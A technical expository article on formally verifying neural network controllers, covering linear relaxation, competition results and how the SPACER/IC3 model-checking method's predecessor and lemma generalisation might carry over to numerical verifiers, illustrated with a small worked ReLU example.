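# Generalising bad states in the numerical verification of neural network controllers

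## The safety of a neural network controller and the sets used to check it

A neural network controller takes measurements of a machine's current state, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and returns a command, such as an acceleration. Engineers have built such controllers for drones, road vehicles and legged robots, often by reinforcement learning or by training the network to imitate a slower conventional controller. Simulations and test drives sample only finitely many starting conditions, while a safety requirement usually covers a continuum of them. Formal verification therefore tries to prove mathematically that no run from any permitted starting state ever enters a forbidden state.

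### The closed loop and a small example

The controller and the machine form a closed loop. The state determines the command, and the state and command together determine the next state. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write this loop in discrete time as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), where π is the network and f describes the machine, which engineers call the plant. Once training has fixed π, the right-hand side is a single function of the current state.

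A safety problem adds a set of initial states, in which a run may begin, and a set of bad states, which it must never enter. In *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), a system avoids its bad states over T steps if the set of states it can reach at each step from 0 to T contains no bad state. (The full definition also allows bounded disturbances and requires every run to reach a goal set.) Safety for unlimited time requires that no bad state be reachable at any step.

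The following one-dimensional system illustrates these definitions and is small enough to check by hand. The state is a number x. The network has a single neuron and computes u(x) = max(0, x − 1). The plant moves the state to x' = x/2 + u(x). Runs begin in [0, 1], and every x ≥ 3 is bad. A run that has reached 3 has failed, so the analysis only needs to consider current states in the domain [0, 3].

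When x ≤ 1, the network outputs zero and the state halves. When x > 1, the two terms combine to give x' = 3x/2 − 1. The state 2 is a fixed point, since 3 · 2/2 − 1 = 2. It is unstable because a state 2 + e moves to 2 + 3e/2, so any deviation from 2 grows by half at each step while the state stays above 1. Four trajectories show the effect.

| Step | From 1 | From 1.8 | From 2 | From 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
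| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.55 | 2 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.325 | 2 | 2.675 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.9875 | 2 | 3.0125 |

From any start below 2, the state drifts down towards 0. From any start above 2, it eventually reaches a bad state, taking longer the closer it starts to 2. A run from 2.01 first passes 3 at the twelfth step, so a correct proof of safety over ten steps would miss the failure. From the actual initial states, [0, 1], the state halves at every step, and the system stays safe indefinitely.

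### Linear regions, polytopes and approximations

The function max(0, z) in the example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, one of the most common functions used in neural networks. A neuron is active when its input z is positive, and it then outputs z unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. When the status of every neuron is fixed, a ReLU network computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). A set of inputs on which all the statuses stay the same is a linear region. The example has two linear regions, [0, 1] and [1, 3], which share the point 1, where both formulas agree.

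A polytope is a region bounded by finitely many flat faces. A computer can store it as a list of linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b, each of which describes a half-space. For example, the interval [0, 1] is the polytope given by −x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1. An affine function maps a polytope to a polytope, so if the plant is affine, one step of the closed loop maps a polytope to a finite union of polytopes, one for each linear region of the controller that the starting polytope meets.

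The image of a set is the set of states that one step can reach from it. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) defines the forward reachable set at step t + 1 as the image of the reachable set at step t. The predecessor set of a given set contains the states from which one step leads into it. In the example, 3x/2 − 1 ≥ 3 holds when x ≥ 8/3, so the predecessors of the bad states within the domain are the interval [8/3, 3]. For real networks, predecessor sets are much harder to compute than images, partly because the networks' weight matrices have no inverse.

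Exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so verifiers use approximations. An outer approximation contains the whole set and possibly other states, while an inner approximation contains only states in the set, but possibly not all of them. For the predecessor set [8/3, 3], the interval [2.5, 3] is an outer approximation and [2.7, 3] is an inner one. If an outer approximation of the reachable states contains no bad state, the system is safe. If an inner approximation of the predecessors of the bad states contains a reachable state, the system is unsafe.

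### How numerical verifiers work

Numerical verifiers avoid listing all the linear regions by replacing each ReLU with straight-line bounds, which is called linear relaxation. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Li and colleagues give the upper bound as the chord joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower bound as any line αz with α between 0 and 1. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron has only one possible status and needs no approximation.

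On the domain [0, 3] of the example, z = x − 1 runs from −1 to 2, and the chord works out as 2x/3. Adding the plant's x/2 gives

x/2 + α(x − 1) ≤ x' ≤ 7x/6.

At x = 1 the true next state is 1/2, while the upper bound is 7/6. In a network with several layers, the verifier starts from the output and substitutes such bounds layer by layer until the bound depends only on the input. For each neuron, it chooses the upper or lower line according to the sign of the neuron's coefficient. This pass goes "backward" through the layers, not in time, and according to Li and colleagues it takes about as long as computing a gradient.

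The bounds hold only on the region the verifier computed them for, and their quality depends on that region's size. Applying the bound 7x/6 repeatedly from [0, 1] raises the upper limit on the state to 2.94 after seven steps and 3.43 after eight, so the bad states seem reachable. On [0, 1] alone, however, z is never positive, so the neuron stays inactive and the relaxation gives x' = x/2 exactly. The reachable sets are then [0, 1/2], [0, 1/4] and so on. Akinwande and colleagues make the general point that an inconclusive result from an outer approximation does not imply that the system is unsafe.

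A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and solvers handle very large ones quickly. The relaxed network consists of linear inequalities, so a linear program can optimise over it. Everett and colleagues enclose the next states in a polytope. They choose the directions of its faces in advance, then solve one linear program per face to find how far out that face has to lie.

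A mixed-integer linear program also contains variables restricted to whole numbers, which lets it describe a ReLU exactly. In the example, let y be the network's output and let d be 0 or 1, with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ x − 1, y ≤ 2d and y ≤ x − d. Setting d = 0 forces y = 0 and x ≤ 1, and setting d = 1 forces y = x − 1 and x ≥ 1. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the largest y that the constraints allow is 2x/3, which is the chord again. The relaxation is thus the exact description without the requirement that each neuron be either active or inactive.

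Branch and bound recovers the lost precision by splitting the domain into cases. One example is the claim that, from anywhere in [0, 3], the state falls by at most 0.6 in one step. The fall is x − x' = x/2 − max(0, x − 1), and its true maximum is 1/2, at x = 1. With α = 0 as the slope of the lower line, the only bound available on the fall is x/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = 3 and so can't prove the claim. Splitting the domain at 1 gives two cases. On [0, 1] the neuron is inactive and the fall is x/2. On [1, 3] it is active and the fall is 1 − x/2. The fall is at most 1/2 in both cases, which proves the claim. A better slope would have made the split unnecessary here, since α = 1/2 bounds the fall by exactly 1/2 everywhere. Verifiers do tune these slopes, but in larger networks tuning is often not enough, because the method relaxes each neuron separately.

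α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, can combine these parts in different orders. On a typical control problem it first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, it runs one pass of bound propagation over the whole input box. Only if the bounds are too loose does it begin to split, typically along the input coordinate with the greatest estimated effect on the bound, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or, when time runs out, neither. Other verifiers split on the status of a neuron instead of on the input. CLIPPER, the algorithm of Akinwande and colleagues, does both, and it can also split on the state at an intermediate time step.

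### Why exact verification is hard

Checking a linear property of a ReLU network takes a single linear program once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive. The general problem is hard because n neurons can be fixed in up to 2^n ways. A network of 100 neurons has about 10^30 combinations, although most of them may correspond to no actual input. A closed loop unrolled over T steps contains T copies of the network, and so T times as many neurons.

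In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm for neural network verification grows exponentially. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) call the problem NP-complete in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, citing the 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues on the solver Reluplex. An NP-complete problem is also NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

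A quick way to decide whether a ReLU network's output can reach a given value would also give a quick way to solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is three variables or negated variables joined by "or". To encode this, the network has one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x represents the variable's negation. For a clause whose three entries have the values a, b and c, the neuron max(0, 1 − a − b − c) outputs 0 if at least one entry is 1, and 1 if all three are 0. For each variable, the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so it penalises inputs that are neither true nor false. The network's output is the sum of these terms over all clauses and variables, so it can reach 0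 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

### Symbolic model checking

Computer scientists developed a separate tradition of verification for hardware and software. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe model checking as an exhaustive exploration of all possible executions of a discrete model, which ends either in a proof that the specification holds or in a counterexample trace, a concrete run that violates it. Symbolic model checkers do not visit states one at a time. They represent a whole set of states by a logical formula, and the system's behaviour by another formula that relates the current state to the next. For the example, that second formula is

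(x ≤ 1 and x' = x/2) or (x > 1 and x' = 3x/2 − 1).

A solver for such formulas can work in exact rational arithmetic. It returns the boundary of the predecessor set as the fraction 8/3, whereas a numerical verifier stores a rounded decimal. Exact solving is harder for neural networks because every ReLU adds another "or" to the formula. Li and colleagues report that methods built on general-purpose solvers of this kind typically scale poorly, in part because they make little use of graphics processors.

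### What verifiers can handle now

The best record of closed-loop verification is ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition whose organisers run all tools on the same hardware. The 2025 edition applied five tools to twelve benchmarks, including a cruise controller, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a quadrotor. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. They have at most 6 outputs, except for the collision-avoidance networks, which output a score for each of nine possible advisories. Other tools can analyse larger networks, but without a plant in the loop.

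Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on the same twelve benchmarks and report widely varying times. The quadrotor benchmark has 12 state variables, a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and a horizon of 50 control steps. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, needed 3,466 seconds and 1,024 separate boxes of initial states, and JuliaReach could not decide it. None of the four tools settled the spacecraft-docking benchmark. CORA's simulations of it looked stable, but its outer approximation of the reachable states grew far too large over time.

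Network size explains only part of the difficulty. In the cart-and-pole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement extends to ten seconds, so approximation errors can build up over 500 control steps. CORA verified this benchmark only with the initial set shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. Training also matters. The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture, and CORA took 412 seconds to verify the conventionally trained one but 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained to withstand uncertainty about the state. A large number of state variables is not an obstacle in itself, since Everett and colleagues had already applied their linear-relaxation method to a 270-state system in 2021.

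Most plants in the competition evolve in continuous time. Akinwande and colleagues converted its 2025 problems to discrete time, which the worked example also uses, and CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold and computed reachable sets for the four systems whose specifications fail. No tool in their comparison solved the quadrotor or docking problem in discrete time, and they still regard scalability as the central obstacle.

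These tools mainly propagate sets forward from the initial states over a fixed horizon. SPACER, a symbolic model checker, also works backward from the bad states. It expands each state that leads to a bad one into a region, so that one step of the proof can rule out the whole region. Can a numerical verifier of neural network controllers do the same, using polytopes, linear bounds and floating-point solvers instead of formulas and exact arithmetic? If only parts of the method carry over, which ones, and what prevents the rest from doing so?

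## How SPACER widens bad states and blocks them

SPACER descends from IC3, a model checker that Aaron Bradley wrote for hardware designs, in which a state is a list of bits. IC3 came third in the 2010 hardware model checking competition, narrowly behind two mature systems that each combined several methods. Each of its solver calls covers a single step of the design, whereas most model checkers of the time unrolled the design over many steps and gave the solver one large formula, much as an unrolled closed loop contains many copies of its network. Bradley (2011) reports in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* that a typical run of IC3 makes tens of thousands of solver calls and produces hundreds or thousands of intermediate lemmas.

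Een, Mishchenko and Brayton simplified the algorithm in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability* and named it property-directed reachability (PDR). Hoder and Bjørner then extended it from bits to arithmetic as GPDR. Komuravelli, Gurfinkel and Chaki introduced SPACER in *SMT-based Model Checking for Recursive Programs* (2014). SPACER closes a gap in GPDR's search for counterexamples and is now part of the solver Z3.

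### Frames and obligations

IC3 maintains a list of frames, F_0 to F_N. The frame F_0 is the set of initial states, and each later frame F_i is an outer approximation of the states reachable within i steps. The algorithm keeps three facts true throughout:

- F_i lies inside F_{i+1}.
- Every step from a state in F_i ends in F_{i+1}.
- No frame before the last contains a bad state.

SPACER stores each frame after F_0 as a list of lemmas, which are constraints that every state in the frame satisfies. A new frame has no lemmas, so it contains every state, and each added lemma makes it smaller.

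An obligation is a pair (q, i), where q is a set of states that lead to bad ones. To meet it, the algorithm must show that no state in q is reachable within i steps. The search begins with the bad states themselves as an obligation at the last frame. For each obligation, a solver looks for values of x and x' that satisfy

F_{i−1}(x) and T(x, x') and q(x'),

where T is the formula that relates the current state to the next. In other words, can any state in the previous frame reach q in one step?

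If the answer is yes, the solver returns a step from some x in F_{i−1} to some x' in q. The state x may be reachable, or it may be in the frame only because the frame over-approximates the reachable states. To find out, the algorithm widens x into a region p of states that all lead into q, and makes p an obligation at frame i − 1. If p contains an initial state, a real run leads from that state to a bad state, so the system is unsafe.

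If the answer is no, no run can enter q at steps 1 to i, because F_{i−1} contains every state reachable within i − 1 steps. If q also contains no initial state, the algorithm can add a lemma that excludes q, and it tries to choose one that excludes much more. The pseudocode below shows the whole procedure.

```
F[0] = the initial states;  N = 0
repeat:
    while F[N] contains a bad state:
        if block(bad states, N) fails: return UNSAFE
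    N = N + 1
    F[N] = all states
    for i = 1, ..., N-1 and each lemma L in F[i]:
        if every step from F[i] ends in a state that satisfies L:
            add L to F[i+1]
    if F[i] = F[i+1] for some i from 1 to N-1: return SAFE

block(q, i):
    if q contains an initial state: fail
    while some step leads from F[i-1] into q:
        p = a region around the start of that step,
            from which every state can step into q
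        if block(p, i-1) fails: fail
    L = a constraint that holds for the initial states and for
        every state one step from F[i-1], but for no state in q
    add L to F[1], ..., F[i]
```

The lemma can go into every frame up to F_i because the earlier frames are smaller. If no step from F_{i−1} leads into the excluded region, no step from F_{i−2} does either. Practical implementations replace the recursion with a queue and handle the obligation with the lowest frame number first. Een and colleagues also carry each obligation forward to later frames, since a state that leads to a bad one is dangerous at every step. This lets PDR find counterexamples longer than the current list of frames.

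The frames give the backward search information about where runs begin. In *Understanding IC3*, a later explanation of the algorithm, Bradley identifies the lack of this information as the main weakness of pure backward search, which may spend time on predecessors that no run could come near. IC3 considers only predecessors that its lemmas have not yet excluded.

The procedure leaves open how to widen x into p after a yes and which lemma to add after a no. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls these operations SAT generalisation and UNSAT generalisation, after the solver's answers, "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable". The terms predecessor generalisation and lemma generalisation name the same operations by what they produce.

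### Widening a predecessor

For hardware, Een and colleagues widen predecessors by simulation. They take the state the solver returned, replace one of its bits with the value "unknown" and simulate one step. If the unknown value does not reach any bit that q depends on, q follows regardless of the replaced bit's value, so they drop that bit from the description of the state. Each dropped bit doubles the number of states in the region.

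Numbers need a different method, because a state variable can take infinitely many values. SPACER uses model-based projection. Let φ(x, y) be a formula, and let M be a model of it, meaning a choice of values for x and y that makes φ true. Model-based projection takes φ and M and returns a formula ψ(x), in which y no longer appears, with two properties:

- M satisfies ψ.
- ψ(x) implies ∃y φ(x, y), which reads "there is some y for which φ(x, y) is true".

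In SPACER, x is the current state, y is the next state, and φ(x, y) is the conjunction of T(x, y) and q(y). The formula ∃y φ(x, y) describes the set of all predecessors of q. The result ψ is an inner approximation of that set that always contains the state the solver found.

The original definition by Komuravelli, Gurfinkel and Chaki also requires that the projection return only finitely many different formulas over all the models of φ, and that these together cover the whole predecessor set. Without this condition, a trivial method that substitutes the model's value for y would qualify. Suppose that in the worked example the solver finds the step from 2.8 to 3.2. Substituting 3.2 for y turns y = 3x/2 − 1 into 3.2 = 3x/2 − 1, so ψ is the single point x = 2.8. This satisfies both properties above, but the next models might be 2.81 and 2.811, each giving another single point. Komuravelli, Bjørner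 and colleagues (2015), in *Compositional Verification of Procedural Programs using Horn Clauses over Integers and Arrays*, call this method the substitution approach and reserve the term "finite" for projections that avoid the problem.

A finite projection starts from a standard procedure for removing y exactly. Such a procedure usually produces a long list of cases joined by "or", often exponentially many. Model-based projection computes only the case that is true at M. In the example, φ is

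[(x ≤ 1 and y = x/2) or (x > 1 and y = 3x/2 − 1)] and y ≥ 3.

At x = 2.8 the second case is true. Replacing y with 3x/2 − 1 gives 3x/2 − 1 ≥ 3, so ψ is x ≥ 8/3. The projection recovers the entire predecessor set from a single step. For a larger ReLU network with an affine plant, picking the case that is true at M means fixing every neuron at its status at M, so ψ describes a polytope inside one linear region.

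Replacing y is harder when x doesn't determine its value. Suppose gusts of wind can shift the next state by up to 0.1 in either direction, so that for x > 1 the next state y lies between 3x/2 − 1.1 and 3x/2 − 0.9. Now y has two lower bounds, 3x/2 − 1.1 and the 3 that defines the bad states. For rational arithmetic, the method of Komuravelli, Gurfinkel and Chaki replaces y with the lower bound that is greatest at M.

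If x = 2.7 and y = 3.1 in M, the two lower bounds on y are 2.95 and 3, so the larger one, 3, replaces y. The remaining constraints are 3x/2 − 1.1 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 3x/2 − 0.9, which hold for x between 2.6 and about 2.733. If x = 2.9 in M instead, the larger lower bound is 3x/2 − 1.1, and ψ becomes x ≥ 2.733. Together, these two projections cover the predecessor set with wind, x ≥ 2.6. Each projection takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

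With a fixed set of lemmas, a finite projection can produce only finitely many new obligations at each frame, so the backward search over a fixed number of frames must finish. GPDR instead builds its obligations from the values in the model. Gurfinkel (2015) explains in *IC3, PDR, and Friends* that GPDR can therefore alternate forever between finding predecessors and excluding them, without completing a frame.

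A smaller region is sometimes more useful than the widest one. *Global Guidance for Local Generalization in Model Checking* (V K, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example program with two whole-number variables, a and b, that both start at 0. Each step adds b to a and then adds 1 to b. The bad states are those with a < 0. Their predecessors are the states with a + b < 0, the predecessors of those have a + 2b < −1, and every further step back tilts the boundary again. SPACER excludes one such half-space after another and never arrives at the simple invariant a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. V K and colleagues found that the search succeeds if it shrinks a region such as a + 3b ≤ −4 to the box a ≤ 32, b ≤ −12, because excluding boxes leads it to the lemma b ≥ 0. A numerical method that can only find boxes inside the predecessor set would therefore miss part of that set, but it might still lead to a proof.

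Whatever its shape, the region must stay inside the predecessor set for SPACER's counterexamples to be real. If p contained states that don't lead into q, finding an initial state in p would not prove that q is reachable. Fan and colleagues relax this rule in their hardware model checker, where a language model proposes the regions. They allow a region to include states outside the predecessor set that the language model predicts are unreachable. Before the search starts on such a region, a solver checks that no run of the relevant length enters it. If one does, the proposal goes back to the language model.

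### Widening a lemma

When the answer is no, the easiest lemma to produce is "not q", but it is often nearly useless. For example, if q is a conjunction of conditions on 100 bits, it may describe a single state, and the lemma then removes only that state from the frame.

IC3 strengthens such lemmas by dropping literals. A literal is a condition on one bit in hardware, such as "bit 7 is 1", and typically one linear inequality in numerical problems. Removing a literal from q enlarges the region q describes, so its negation excludes more states. If q is a polytope, dropping a literal removes one of its faces and extends the region past where that face was.

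Many solvers can return the conditions they used to reach a contradiction, called an unsatisfiable core. The contradiction doesn't depend on literals of q outside the core, so the algorithm can drop them with almost no extra computation. Suppose the obligation in the worked example were the single state 2.8 at frame 1, written as x ≥ 2.8 and x ≤ 2.8. One step from [0, 1] ends at 1/2 or below, so x ≥ 2.8 is enough for a contradiction. Dropping x ≤ 2.8 extends the region to everything from 2.8 upward.

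After using the core, IC3 tries to remove the remaining literals one at a time, calling the solver again after each removal. If the answer is still no and the region still contains no initial state, IC3 leaves the literal out. Een and colleagues report that removing literals takes about 80% of PDR's running time, and they consider short lemmas crucial to its performance.

Bradley also found a way to make a no more likely. When the solver checks a candidate lemma L, it can assume that L already holds before the step:

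F_{i−1}(x) and L(x) and T(x, x') imply L(x').

A lemma L is inductive relative to F_{i−1} if it passes this check and all initial states satisfy it. The check can assume L before the step because L holds at the start of every run and each step preserves it, up to step i. For example, let F_{i−1} be the domain [0, 3] and let L be x ≤ 1.5. Without the assumption, the check fails because a step from 3 ends at 3.5. With the assumption, the step starts at 1.5 or below and ends at 1.25 or below, so the check succeeds.

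One lemma can also help prove another in this way. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley considers a program that starts with x = 1 and y = 1. Each step adds the current x to y and increases x by 1. The property y ≥ 1 always holds, but it is not inductive, because the state x = −1, y = 1 leads to y = 0. The lemma x ≥ 0 is inductive by itself. Once a frame contains it, y cannot decrease, so y ≥ 1 is inductive relative to that frame.

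### Interpolation

Dropping literals can only reuse the inequalities that q already contains. The obligation x ≥ 3 is a single inequality, and removing it would leave the whole state space, which includes the initial states. To lower the boundary below 3, the algorithm needs an inequality that is not in the obligation.

SPACER obtains new inequalities by Craig interpolation. Let A and B be two formulas that cannot both be true. An interpolant is a formula I with three properties:

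- A implies I.
- I and B cannot both be true.
- I contains only variables that A and B share.

In SPACER, A describes the initial states and all states reachable in one step from F_{i−1}. The lemma must keep all of these states. B is the obligation q. A and B share only the next-state variables, so the interpolant I constrains a single state, as a lemma must. Solvers can extract an interpolant from their proof that A and B contradict each other, and for linear inequalities a linear program can compute one.

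V K and colleagues illustrate the difference with the bad state x = 1, y = 1. Dropping literals yields some part of the clause "x ≠ 1 or y ≠ 1", while interpolation might yield x ≠ y, which excludes every state where x = y and relates two variables that the obligation mentions only separately.

Many interpolants usually exist, and the definition gives no way to pick the best one. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, describes them as candidates for invariants, because an interpolant separates the two sets at one point in a run but later steps may not preserve it. Which interpolant the solver produces can depend on accidental details of its proof. V K and colleagues found a small program on which SPACER adds lemmas forever, each true only for runs of limited length. Swapping two initial assignments makes the problem trivial, even though the program's meaning stays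 the same.

Their remedy is to look at the accumulated lemmas together. A series of similar lemmas often suggests a single stronger one, which the algorithm can propose and check. GSPACER, their extension of SPACER, outperformed the original on problems from the 2018 and 2019 competitions for solvers of this kind. Switching interpolation off hardly changed GSPACER's results, whereas SPACER performed poorly without it. Good lemmas therefore don't have to come from good interpolants, which matters when exact interpolants take a lot of computation.

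### From lemmas to an invariant

A lemma in frame F_i holds for the first i steps and may fail afterwards. After completing the last frame, the algorithm adds a new one and tries to push each lemma forward. If every step from F_i ends in a state that satisfies the lemma, the lemma also belongs in F_{i+1}.

If all the lemmas of a frame F_i move forward and F_i equals F_{i+1}, then every step from F_i ends in F_i, so no run can leave it. The frame also contains the initial states and excludes the bad ones. It is therefore an inductive invariant, which proves the system safe for unlimited time even though each solver call covers at most one step.

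This must eventually happen in hardware, because there are finitely many states and the frames can't keep growing from one to the next beyond that number. But with n bits, that argument allows up to 2^n frames, and Een and colleagues note that it doesn't explain why PDR performs well in practice. Even this guarantee doesn't hold when states are real-valued.

How soon two frames become equal depends on the lemmas. Fan and colleagues describe two identical copies of a small controller that should always finish at the same moment. Searching backward, IC3 finds a potential predecessor in which one copy is done while the other is still working. A conventional tool drops literals until only a condition on a single bit remains. The resulting lemma is, in effect, that the first copy is not yet done, which is true after one step but false later. Given the design, their language model proposed the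 lemma that both copies are always in the same state, which helps to prove the property at every step. With such proposals, their system solved 10 of 14 hardware problems within an hour each, including four that none of the three tools it was compared with could solve. Choosing what to generalise to is still an open problem even for hardware, fifteen years after IC3.

### Two searches on the worked example

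In the worked example, runs begin in [0, 1], every x ≥ 3 is bad, and F_0 contains no bad state. The new frame F_1 has no lemmas and contains the bad state 3, so the first obligation is x ≥ 3 at frame 1. One step from [0, 1] ends in [0, 1/2], so it cannot reach x ≥ 3. The lemma must include [0, 1] and exclude every x ≥ 3, but its boundary can lie anywhere in between.

Suppose first that the algorithm always adds the weakest lemma, the negation of the obligation. F_1 becomes x < 3. That lemma doesn't hold in F_2, because a state such as 2.8 satisfies it and steps to 3.2. The search then looks for a way from F_1 to a bad state, projects the result to x ≥ 8/3 and excludes that region from F_1. With each new frame, this repeats one step further back. The table lists the strict upper bound on x in each frame.

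| Last frame | F_1 | F_2 | F_3 | F_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | | | |
| 2 | 2.667 | 3 | | |
| 3 | 2.444 | 2.667 | 3 | |
| 4 | 2.296 | 2.444 | 2.667 | 3 |

For any threshold t above 2, the states that step to t or beyond are those with x ≥ 2(t + 1)/3. This new threshold is two thirds as far from the fixed point 2 as the old one. Starting from 3, the thresholds are therefore 2 + (2/3)^k for k = 0, 1, 2, ..., which approach 2 but never reach it. No two frames are ever equal, so the search never ends, even though the system is safe and every projection returned the complete predecessor set. With these weak lemmas, SPACER performs an exact backward search, and its frames don't use the fact that all runs begin at 1 or below.

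Now suppose interpolation returns x ≤ 1.5 for the first obligation. From any state that satisfies this lemma, the next state is at most 3 · 1.5/2 − 1 = 1.25, so the lemma moves forward to F_2. The two frames are then equal, which completes the proof after one obligation and one lemma.

The same happens for x ≤ c with any c from 1 to 2. If c is below 1, the lemma excludes initial states. If c is from 1 to 2, a state at or below c moves to at most 1/2 if its neuron is inactive and at most 3c/2 − 1 if it is active, and neither limit exceeds c. If c is between 2 and 3, then 3c/2 − 1 is greater than c, so the state x = c moves above c. For example, the lemma x ≤ 2.5 is true of every reachable state and excludes every bad one, but it is not inductive because 2.5 moves to 2.75.

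SPACER can recover from a poor first lemma. If F_1 has the lemma x ≤ 2.5, a later obligation at frame 1 is x ≥ 2.444, and SPACER must choose a new boundary between 1 and 2.444. As the obligations approach 2, a larger share of the available range gives an inductive lemma. The search continues forever only if the solver keeps placing the boundary in the shrinking gap just above 2.

In this system, predecessor generalisation completes each backward step in one solver call, whereas handling states one at a time would have taken infinitely many. Lemma generalisation ends the search, and it could have done so from the single state 2.8, since x ≤ 1.5 excludes that state too.

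### What SPACER adds for programs with procedures

A procedure is a named piece of code that other parts of a program can call. SPACER analyses each procedure separately instead of replacing every call with a copy of the procedure's code. The number of copies could grow exponentially, and a procedure that calls itself would need infinitely many. SPACER keeps two kinds of facts about each procedure. A summary fact is an outer approximation that holds for every combination of input and output possible within a given depth of nested calls. A reachability fact is an inner approximation that describes only inputs and outputs that really occur.

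Komuravelli, Gurfinkel and Chaki demonstrate this on a small program. The main procedure takes a number m₀, applies a procedure T to it once and a procedure D twice, and ends with m. D subtracts 1. T returns its input unchanged if it is zero or negative. Otherwise, T subtracts 2, calls itself and adds 1 to the result. The claim is that m₀ ≥ 2m + 4.

SPACER first records the reachability fact that D can turn d₀ into d₀ − 1, which lets it step over both calls to D without analysing D again. The claim can then fail only if T can turn some t₀ into a t with t₀ < 2t. SPACER makes this an obligation for T alone, finds that it can't happen at the current call depth and adds the summary fact t₀ ≥ 2t. Together with the summary fact that D lowers its input by at least 1, this proves the claim. The facts also hold for calls of any depth, since the outer call to T satisfies t₀ ≥ 2t whenever the inner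 one does.

Reachability facts guarantee that SPACER will find a counterexample if the program has one and the solver can decide every formula it receives. GPDR lacks this guarantee. On three versions of a set of 799 C programs from a 2014 software verification competition, SPACER solved 758, 710 and 716, between four and nine more than GPDR. On 2,908 programs with only true-or-false variables, it solved 13 fewer. SPACER's main advantage in that experiment was speed, as it was faster on most of the C programs. In their 2015 study of 215 difficult device drivers, Komuravelli and colleagues found that keeping procedures separate worked clearly better than copying their code into each call.

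SPACER takes its problems as constrained Horn clauses, a logical format that can express loops and procedure calls. *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses* (2026) still describes it as IC3 with summaries from interpolation and reachability facts from model-based projection. A neural network closed loop, written as one formula that relates the current state to the next, contains no procedure calls. For such problems, Gurfinkel notes, SPACER is equivalent to a version of IC3 that finds predecessors by model-based projection and lemmas by interpolation. Komuravelli and colleagues list what the framework needs to support a new kind of formula: a solver that returns a model whenever a formula is satisfiable, a model-based projection and an interpolation procedure. A numerical version for neural networks would need all three.

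## Finding whole regions that lead to bad states

In the worked example, a single projection from the state 2.8 gave the complete predecessor set, x ≥ 8/3, because all the predecessors of the bad states lie in one linear region. A controller with a few hundred neurons can have hundreds of thousands of linear regions, and the predecessors of the bad states may lie in many of them. A numerical method can find the exact piece of the predecessor set inside one linear region with very little computation. Larger regions require either much more computation or some loss of precision.

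### Projection within one linear region

Suppose the plant is affine, x' = Ax + Bu + c, and a solver has found a state s from which one step leads into a polytope q. Running the network on s shows which neurons are active there. If every neuron keeps that status, the command is an affine function of the state, u = Cx + d. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, write this function as a product of the weight matrices and diagonal matrices that have a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one.

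To eliminate the next state, model-based projection then only has to replace x' with (A + BC)x + Bd + c in each inequality of q. Each face of q contributes one half-space to the result ψ. Each neuron contributes another, which keeps its input on the same side of zero as at s. For a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, like the quadrotor's in the 2026 competition, ψ has up to 192 half-spaces besides those from q. Some will be redundant, and solving one linear program per half-space can identify which to remove.

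The polytope ψ contains s and lies inside the predecessor set. The projection can produce only finitely many results, because there are finitely many combinations of statuses. It therefore has all the properties SPACER requires, but ψ may be small. Suppose the target in the worked example were x ≥ 0.4 instead of x ≥ 3. Its predecessors in the domain form the interval [0.8, 3], which crosses the boundary between the two linear regions at 1. A projection from the state 2 gives [1, 3], and covering the rest takes another projection from a state such as 0.9.

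With N neurons, up to 2^N projections could be necessary. Vincent and Schwager report that N^n, where n is the number of inputs, is a better estimate of how many combinations of statuses actually occur. For 192 neurons and 12 inputs, that is still about 10^27.

### Collecting the pieces from all linear regions

An exact method has to gather the pieces from every linear region that contains predecessors. In *The inverse problem for neural networks*, Forets and Schilling (2023) work backward from the output layer. If a layer computes y = Wx + b, the condition c·y ≤ d on its output becomes (cW)x ≤ d − c·b on its input. This is again a substitution, so W doesn't need an inverse. The number of pieces grows at the ReLUs, where each combination of statuses can contribute its own polytope, so k layers of n neurons can produce up to 2^(kn) of them.

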